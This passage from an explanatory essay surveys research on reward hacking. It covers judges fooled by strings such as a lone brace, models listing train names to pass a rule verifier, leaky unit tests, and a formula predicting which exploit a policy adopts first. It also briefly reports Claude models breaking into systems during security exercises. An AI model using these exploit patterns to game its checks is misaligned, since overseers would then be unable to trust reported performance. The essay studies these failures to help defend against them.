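| xVerify 0.5B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| xVerify 3B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Qwen2.5 72B looks very reliable here, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a colon as an answer about 90% of the time on grade-school problems. The rates evidently depend heavily on the grader's instructions, the questions and the exact strings.

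The two xVerify models accepted almost none of the fake answers. They were also the only graders in the table that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can manipulate a grader's written reasoning, and that training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant details.

xVerify held up in training as well. When Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version as a grader, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout the run. A learned grader can therefore survive at least one training run, although this doesn't show that it has no exploits. The original second grader also survived its run, even though it accepted empty symbols almost a quarter of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to take advantage of this.

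All these graders had a correct answer to compare with the policy's response. A reward model that has to judge any answer to any request has a much broader task, so these results are weak evidence of how it would compare with a rule.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A rule-based reward is hard to exploit on the property it checks, but it does not measure anything else. The mathematics verifiers almost never accepted a wrong final answer, but they gave a lucky guess the same reward as a proof.

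*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, shows how a model can exploit this. Each task describes several trains and identifies which ones go east. The model has to write a general rule for this, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains and checks that it labels each one correctly.

A model can pass this test by listing the trains that go east instead of finding a general rule. The list labels every train correctly, so the verifier can't distinguish it from a general rule that produces the same labels.

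The researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again to detect answers that were just lists of train names. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They gave each model 1,000 tasks across four levels of difficulty and counted the answers that passed the first check but failed the second.

| Model | Exploits in 1,000 tasks | Exploits in the 250 hardest | Hardest tasks really solved |
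|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

With only the first check, GPT-5 nano would have appeared to solve about 77% of the hardest tasks. Some models also wrote lists that looked like general rules. GPT-5 once wrote a rule whose condition was that the train contained one of several individually named cars.

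None of the models that the researchers believed were trained without rule-based verifiers produced a list. But OpenAI's training methods are not public, and the models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the verifiers caused the behaviour.

A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. The verifier for the first copy checked the labels on the original trains. After about 250 steps, this copy's reward kept rising but its score on the renamed trains levelled off, and the gap between the two reached about 3.5 points, with a maximum reward of 10. The verifier for the second copy renamed the trains before checking the labels, and no gap appeared.

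The verifier that prevented the exploit is still a fixed program with no learned parts. Renaming the trains worked because a list and a general rule then produced different results, so the verifier could reward only the rule. This repair was easy because the researchers already knew what the exploit looked like. Adding a check for a trick that nobody has thought of is harder.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

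Unit tests have a similar limitation because they check a program on only a few inputs. If the only test asks for the largest number in the list 1, 2, 3, a program that always returns the last number will pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a cruder flaw, in which a verifier accepts a program's printed output as evidence that it works. A program could then earn the reward by printing the right text without doing the task. The paper proposes fuzzing verifiers (automatically testing them with many unusual inputs) before training. This is easier with a verifier than with a trained policy because researchers can test the verifier by itself.

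An audit of two public test collections used to train and evaluate coding models found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it checked had gaps in their tests that let at least one wrong solution pass. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested how such gaps affect a policy.

The experiment used a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250 short Python problems. In one set of runs, a program earned the reward by passing the problem's roughly three original tests. In the other, it had to pass about a hundred additional tests instead. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps.

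The original tests often rewarded programs that failed the additional tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these cases and found that about 48% of the programs were actually wrong. The other cases reflected quirks of the tests. In repeat experiments with two other small models, 45% and 63% of such programs were wrong.

Errors from gaps in the tests could be more harmful than random ones because they reward the same wrong program every time the policy writes it. With random errors, a wrong program might be rewarded once and rejected the next time, so the effects tend to cancel out.

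However, the gaps did little damage. They raised the policy's reward by about 8 percentage points, but the policy trained with the additional tests was only 0.2 points better on new problems than the one trained without them. Zhang's statistical test put the likely difference at no more than 0.75 points. The rate of falsely rewarded programs did not grow beyond its level in the first training steps. The models had also written the same wrong programs before any training, so they seem to have been rewarded for existing mistakes without learning to cheat.

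The train tasks may have turned out differently because their exploit is more general. Listing the trains works on every task, so each reward makes the policy more likely to do it again on the next one. A program that happens to pass three tests is usually useless for any other problem. Zhang's models were also small and trained only briefly, and the paper makes no claims about larger models or longer runs.

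After its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises in 2026, Anthropic said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

### Comparing verifiers with an exact score

In most experiments, researchers can only estimate how good an answer is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the quality exactly, including whether the policy gave the right reasons.

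The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control gate, a short list of rules that allows or blocks requests from an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the requested tool and the level of authorisation. These features can combine into 124,416 different requests, few enough for a program to check them all. The policy must state the gate's decision and cite the features that caused it.

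A set of features is sufficient for a decision if fixing their values guarantees that decision, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. For example, if a gate blocks every request that contains a password, containing a password is a minimal sufficient reason for blocking a request.

The exact score combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall, $R$, is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation cites. The score is

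$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine the decision and no others are relevant. Citing just those three gives a score of 1. Citing them along with five irrelevant ones gives $P = 3/8$ and $R = 1$, for a score of about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of imperfect verifier, each with a different flaw:

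- The decision-only verifier ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier rewards citing enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones.
- The recall-only verifier leaves precision out of the score.
- The noisy verifier randomly misreads which features the policy cited.
- The coarse verifier can't distinguish between some similar features.
- The outdated verifier is missing one of the gate's rules.
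- The language-model verifier uses Claude Haiku to identify the cited features, instead of a fixed program.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. The table shows the verifier's own score at the end of training and the true score on gates the policy had not seen. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two runs. The two columns use different gates, so small differences between them don't matter.

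| Verifier used in training | Verifier's own score | True score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Outdated | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Decision-only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Recall-only | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Noisy (15% of features misread) | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |

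The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. With the exact verifier, the average fell to about 4. The two exploited verifiers are simple formulas that correctly calculate what they are supposed to, but neither penalizes irrelevant features.

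The decision-only verifier is closest to the usual rule for mathematics, which checks only the final answer. The policy didn't exploit it, but soon stopped learning. Once every answer to a question stated the right decision, they all scored the same, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Random errors lowered the true score about as much as the sufficiency verifier did, but without an exploit. The verifier with random errors often failed to reward good explanations, so its score was lower than the true one. The outdated verifier also scored explanations too low, but it mostly ranked them in the right order and did no measurable harm.

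The researchers summarised the damage, meaning the loss of true score compared with exact training, as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the answers earned different rewards. They estimated $\beta$ at 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which score them too low. If $s$ is 0.2 and $u$ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.18 points with an optimistic verifier and about 0.08 with a pessimistic one.

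These values come from only 13 runs, and they were much smaller when the researchers repeated the work with different software and hardware. Optimistic verifiers were still worse at the same rate of ranking errors. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven of them. The largest drop was 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs.

If this difference between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers holds for other tasks, it helps explain Huang and colleagues' results. Rules that reject 14% of correct answers are pessimistic, so the policy misses some rewards but has no false rewards to exploit. A language model that accepts a lone brace is optimistic, and the policy can easily write a brace. An equally simple rule could also be optimistic, as the sufficiency verifier was.

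The language-model verifier did no measurable harm, although it has far more capacity than the formulas the policy exploited. This is only one run, and the language model only identified which features an explanation cited. A fixed formula then calculated the score, including the loss of precision from irrelevant features. The experiment therefore mainly compares complete formulas with incomplete ones. It suggests that a learned model can be safe in a verifier when it answers a narrow question and a rule handles the rest, which is roughly how Huang and colleagues used xVerify.

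## How much depends on the search rather than the detector?

Innate detectors may look robust only because nothing has searched for exploits in them as hard as training does in a reward model. If so, building simpler reward sources for AI would help little, because training would search those thoroughly too.

To test this explanation, researchers need to vary the search and the detector separately. Lyu and colleagues did this with AI judges and found a simple formula for how the two combine.

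### Planting the exploits

The experiment used 14 patterns of worthless answer, including a lone opening brace, random characters, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to solve maths problems, with one of seven AI judges as its only source of reward. There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each. At every step the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, 256 in all.

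The policy almost never wrote these patterns on its own. They accounted for only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, and three runs that started from this unmodified policy produced no exploitation. To make exploitation observable in the other runs, the researchers first trained the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with worthless strings that fit the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies, so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage.

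The planted strings made up about a quarter of the examples, so the experiment can show which exploit a policy will find first, but not how often exploitation would begin without the planted strings.

### An audit of seven judges

Before training, Lyu and colleagues submitted an example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often each judge wrongly accepted it. They also measured the accuracy of six of the judges on 1,000 of the policy's real answers, half of them correct. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

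| Judge | Accuracy on real answers | Accepts a lone brace | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 93.3 | 13 | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B | 97.9 | 63 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.7 | 69 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | – | 84.7 | 3.2 |
| xVerify 0.5B | 98.5 | 0.4 or less | 0.4 or less |

The smallest judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of the problems. The largest, a Qwen model released in 2026, accepted a lone brace 85% of the time but rarely accepted any of the others. The researchers also audited another recent model, Qwen3.8 27B, but did not train against it because its highest false positive rate was 1.5%.

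The first two judges in the table are the original and retrained graders from Huang and colleagues' study.

### Exposure

To predict which pattern a policy would exploit, Lyu and colleagues calculated each pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for it. Exposure is the number of rewards that the pattern should earn per step at the start of training.

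For example, one policy claimed in 2.13% of its answers that its "advanced algorithms" had found the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the expected number of accepted uses was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 per step. The same judge accepted an empty appeal to unnamed theorems 90% of the time, but the policy wrote this in only 0.59% of its answers, so the expected number was about 1.4. An audit of the judge alone would have rated the theorems as the greater danger, but in training the policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first, from about step 60.

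That example comes from one of six extra runs. In these runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the most exposed pattern won every time.

In the 36 main runs, the researchers tested the policy every 10 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the most exposed pattern was exploited first. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six of the 12 runs, and it was the pattern the policy wrote most often in only two.

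No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. A pattern usually earned several hundred rewards before taking off, so one with twice the exposure needed about half as many steps.

However, exposure at the start of training predicts the first exploit but not what replaces it, so a pattern that starts below 1.92 can still spread later. In three of the extra runs, a second pattern with a starting exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 spread after the first. By then most of the policy's answers followed the first pattern, and the second had an advantage because the judge accepted it more often than the first.

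### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, it exploited no patterns, even those with exposures as high as 9.4.

The training method offers an explanation. It compares each answer with the seven others to the same problem, so a reward is worth more when few of the others earn one. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers, each accepted answer counts in the policy's update with a weight of

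$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had a weight of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, which made it more than two and a half times as influential on the hard problems. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

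Tricking the reward detector is most attractive to a learner that seldom gets the reward in the intended way. An animal can't stay in that position for long, because it would die if it couldn't find real food most days.

### Changing one factor at a time

Exposure is the product of a property of the searcher and a property of the detector, so a low value of either can prevent exploitation. In the experiment, we can hold one constant and vary the other.

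With the same three starting policies and the same hard problems, policies exploited the retrained grader in all three runs, the original grader in one, and xVerify in none. xVerify's false positive rate was so low that a policy writing only the pattern most successful against it would have had an exposure of only about 1.0. The search was equally intense in all runs, so the difference in outcome came from the judges, which counts against the idea that search explains everything.

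Changing the policy also made a difference. In the main comparison of four judges, patterns took off in 0 of 112 opportunities at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. This trend fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers also compared how well each factor predicted which patterns would take off. If you pick one pattern that took off and one that didn't, exposure ranks them correctly 97% of the time, the false positive rate alone 94%, and the policy's habits alone 85%. How much more important the detector looks depends on the range of each factor in the experiment. The false positive rates ran from almost zero to 90% or more, while the planted doses differed by a factor of only about 13.

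Fixing one flaw in the judge helped only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns. In two of these, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally dominated, but another pattern spread instead, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

All of these results come from one small policy and 14 known patterns. A larger policy might find exploits that nobody thought to audit, and their exposure would be unknown.

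### How an animal's search differs from training

One of these training runs produces 76,800 answers. Three meals a day for 80 years is about 88,000 meals, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain why reward models fare worse. But most meals repeat familiar foods, while a policy's answers vary constantly. Large training runs also produce far more answers, about 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

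Searchers also differ in how much they learn from each attempt. A policy in training gets a score for every answer, and an animal gets its own reward signal just as quickly. A cuckoo chick gets no score for its calls, but over many generations natural selection favours calls that bring more food. A food company learns what people like from tasting panels and sales.

The biggest difference may be that a policy can write any string of tokens, while an animal can eat only what it finds. Chemists don't have the animal's restriction, and they have accidentally made compounds that trigger the sweet receptor but aren't sugars. Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin in 1879 when he noticed at dinner that something from his laboratory had made his food taste sweet. James Schlatter discovered aspartame in 1965 when he licked his finger to pick up a piece of paper.

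People keep accidentally finding molecules that exploit the sweet receptor, so such molecules can't be very rare among the ones people make. The receptor's reliability in our ancestors therefore probably depended more on the food around them than on the receptor itself. This is good evidence that some innate detectors look robust only because nothing has searched properly for ways to exploit them.

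### Automated attacks on a monkey's neurons

A more direct test would give an automated search the same access to a brain that it has to a reward model. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes a system that comes close. A neural network generates images, and electrodes record how strongly a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex responds to each one. A genetic algorithm keeps the images that drew the strongest responses and combines them to make new ones. The search needs only the neuron's responses, much as Zhang and colleagues' search for gibberish needed only a reward model's scores.

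Recording from a brain is slow, so researchers often run the search on a model instead. They train a neural network to predict the neurons' responses, use its gradients to design images, and then show the images to the animal.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, used this method on 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. They changed photographs slightly to alter each site's response as much as possible. After each session they retrained the copy on the monkey's responses and used it to design better attacks.

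Between the second and sixth days, the training data for the copy grew from 20,000 to 100,000 samples, and the smallest changes became 2.7 times as effective, probably because the copy had improved. If the researchers had stopped on the second day, they would have concluded that the neurons were almost three times as robust as the later attacks showed. Random noise had even less effect, which may be why neuroscientists had not noticed this sensitivity.

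By the end, the sites were still only about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary image classifier, but slightly more sensitive than units in classifiers with adversarial training. The neurons are probably more sensitive than this, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect copy, while the attacks on the classifiers used the classifiers themselves. With somewhat larger changes, photographs from a site's least preferred category made it fire 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for unaltered photographs from its favourite category.

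These attacks can also be precise. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to excite chosen sites without disturbing others nearby. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to ordinary photographs. Hard-to-see changes to the photographs raised its average rate to 514 and had little effect on the other sites. Across six experiments in three monkeys, the effects were generally smaller than the copy predicted, so a more accurate copy might allow stronger attacks.

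### Images that mislead people

Changing a neuron's response doesn't necessarily change what someone sees. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. The typical change was about 8% of a pixel's range.

Changes designed by an ordinary neural network had little effect. When a network with adversarial training designed changes of the same size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were meant to make people see a specific different animal, people picked that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Giving them up to 0.8 seconds to look made little difference.

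People's vision was equally robust in both tests, and only the quality of the search differed. Ordinary networks rely on features that people mostly ignore, so they are a poor guide to what will fool a person. Networks with adversarial training are a better guide, though it still took about twice as much change to fool people as to fool these networks.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, found a larger gap between people and ordinary networks when they altered human faces to look like monkey faces. Changing each pixel by less than 2 of 255 brightness levels was typically enough to fool the networks half the time, while fooling people that often took about 27 levels. The researchers note that this exaggerates the difference, because it is much easier to search for an image that fools a network than for one that fools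 a person.

They also turned patches of noise into apparent faces. At the highest level of change, people reported a face 94% of the time. But the most effective method was to blend in a real face, so people were arguably right to report one.

Subtler changes have much weaker effects. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. With unlimited time, people chose the version that networks rated more cat-like only a few percentage points more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on various other adversarial images was weak, and dropped to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice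 of images and the answer options.

### Learned vision is not innate reward

These experiments show that a guided search can fool a brain, but the circuits it fooled are more like a learned reward model than a taste receptor. Experience shapes the inferior temporal cortex, and its neurons respond to complicated combinations of features across a whole image. The search could also adjust a very large number of pixels, whereas an attack on a taste cell would have to find molecules that bind to its receptor.

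None of the experiments tested whether the monkeys or people found the altered images rewarding. They also provide no evidence about the fast face responses in the superior colliculus, where an innate face detector is most likely to be.

Researchers have barely begun to search for images that strongly activate the circuits that give sights their emotional value. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used brain scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer* to build models of the amygdala, which is important for emotion and motivation. They then generated images that strongly activated the models. But they didn't show these images to people, and the models' predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.05 with real amygdala activity, so the images might have little effect on a person's amygdala. The amygdala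 also responds to learned associations as well as innate ones.

There is no fair comparison yet, because nobody in these studies has searched an innate reward circuit as thoroughly as Guo and colleagues searched visual neurons, let alone as thoroughly as training searches a reward model.

### When training itself is the attacker

There are also general reasons to expect the search to matter. Reinforcement learning strongly pushes a policy to exploit its reward model. If developers used the same model only to check a finished system, that system would not have been trained to exploit it. But if they kept adjusting the system until it passed, they would also be searching for exploits, only more slowly.

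A search can take far less computing power than training the system it defeats. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. KataGo isn't a reward source, but the result shows that a system that performs excellently against ordinary opponents can have little protection against one trained to find its weaknesses.

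One reply is that a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible text. If people keep grading the policy's new answers, and developers keep retraining the reward model on those grades, the exploits will appear in the data and people will correct them. A weak reward model would then require more human labour but would not ruin the policy. Developers can also restrict the search by penalising a policy for drifting too far from its starting point, though Lyu and colleagues used no such penalty.

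Whether this works depends on how broadly the reward model generalizes from each correction. A few corrections would be enough if training on one example of gibberish made it reject all gibberish, but people could never keep up if each example removed only one exploit. The evidence is mixed. Two rounds of retraining stopped Bukharin and colleagues' attack, but Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection from others. In the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern, doing so delayed exploitation by only 2,560 and 5,120 answers.

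Corrections also require people who can recognise the exploit. A lone brace is easy to spot, and such obvious failures are probably harmless because developers notice them early. Flattery or a subtly wrong proof is harder to recognise. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might also teach the policy to hide it rather than stop.

### More possible actions, more exploits

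Another argument for the importance of search is that a learner with more possible sequences of actions usually has more exploits available. Suppose a program chooses among 10 actions at each step, and one in a trillion sequences earns the reward without doing the intended task. With 10 steps there are $10^{10}$ sequences, so there will probably be no exploit. With 20 steps there are $10^{20}$, and about 100 million of them are exploits, even though the detector is just as accurate.

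A weak searcher could not find most of these exploits, but learners are getting better at searching and gaining more actions. If developers fix each flaw by hand after a policy finds it, they have to keep up with both trends. They also have limited information about what they want, while the policy can get as many scores as the training budget allows. On this view, an exploit is a high point of the reward as its designers wrote it, not a malfunction. Simple reward sources have no special protection from this, since they describe even less of what the designers want.

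This argument's weak point is its assumption that the share of possible actions that are exploits stays the same. A detector can make that share shrink faster than the number of possible actions grows. R1-Zero could write any text, but its reward on a maths problem depended only on the final answer and the required tags, so writing more text gave it few new ways to get that answer without solving the problem. The argument is stronger for an agent that can edit files or use the internet, because the agent may be able to change the tests or look up the answers.

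Much of the reward hacking developers see today also has more ordinary causes. A task may be impossible because someone forgot to include a file, which leaves cheating as the only way to earn the reward. Developers could prevent some of this by letting the policy report a broken task. They can also use growing search power for defence by training the detector against the policy, as Beigi and colleagues did with their Auditor and Hacker.
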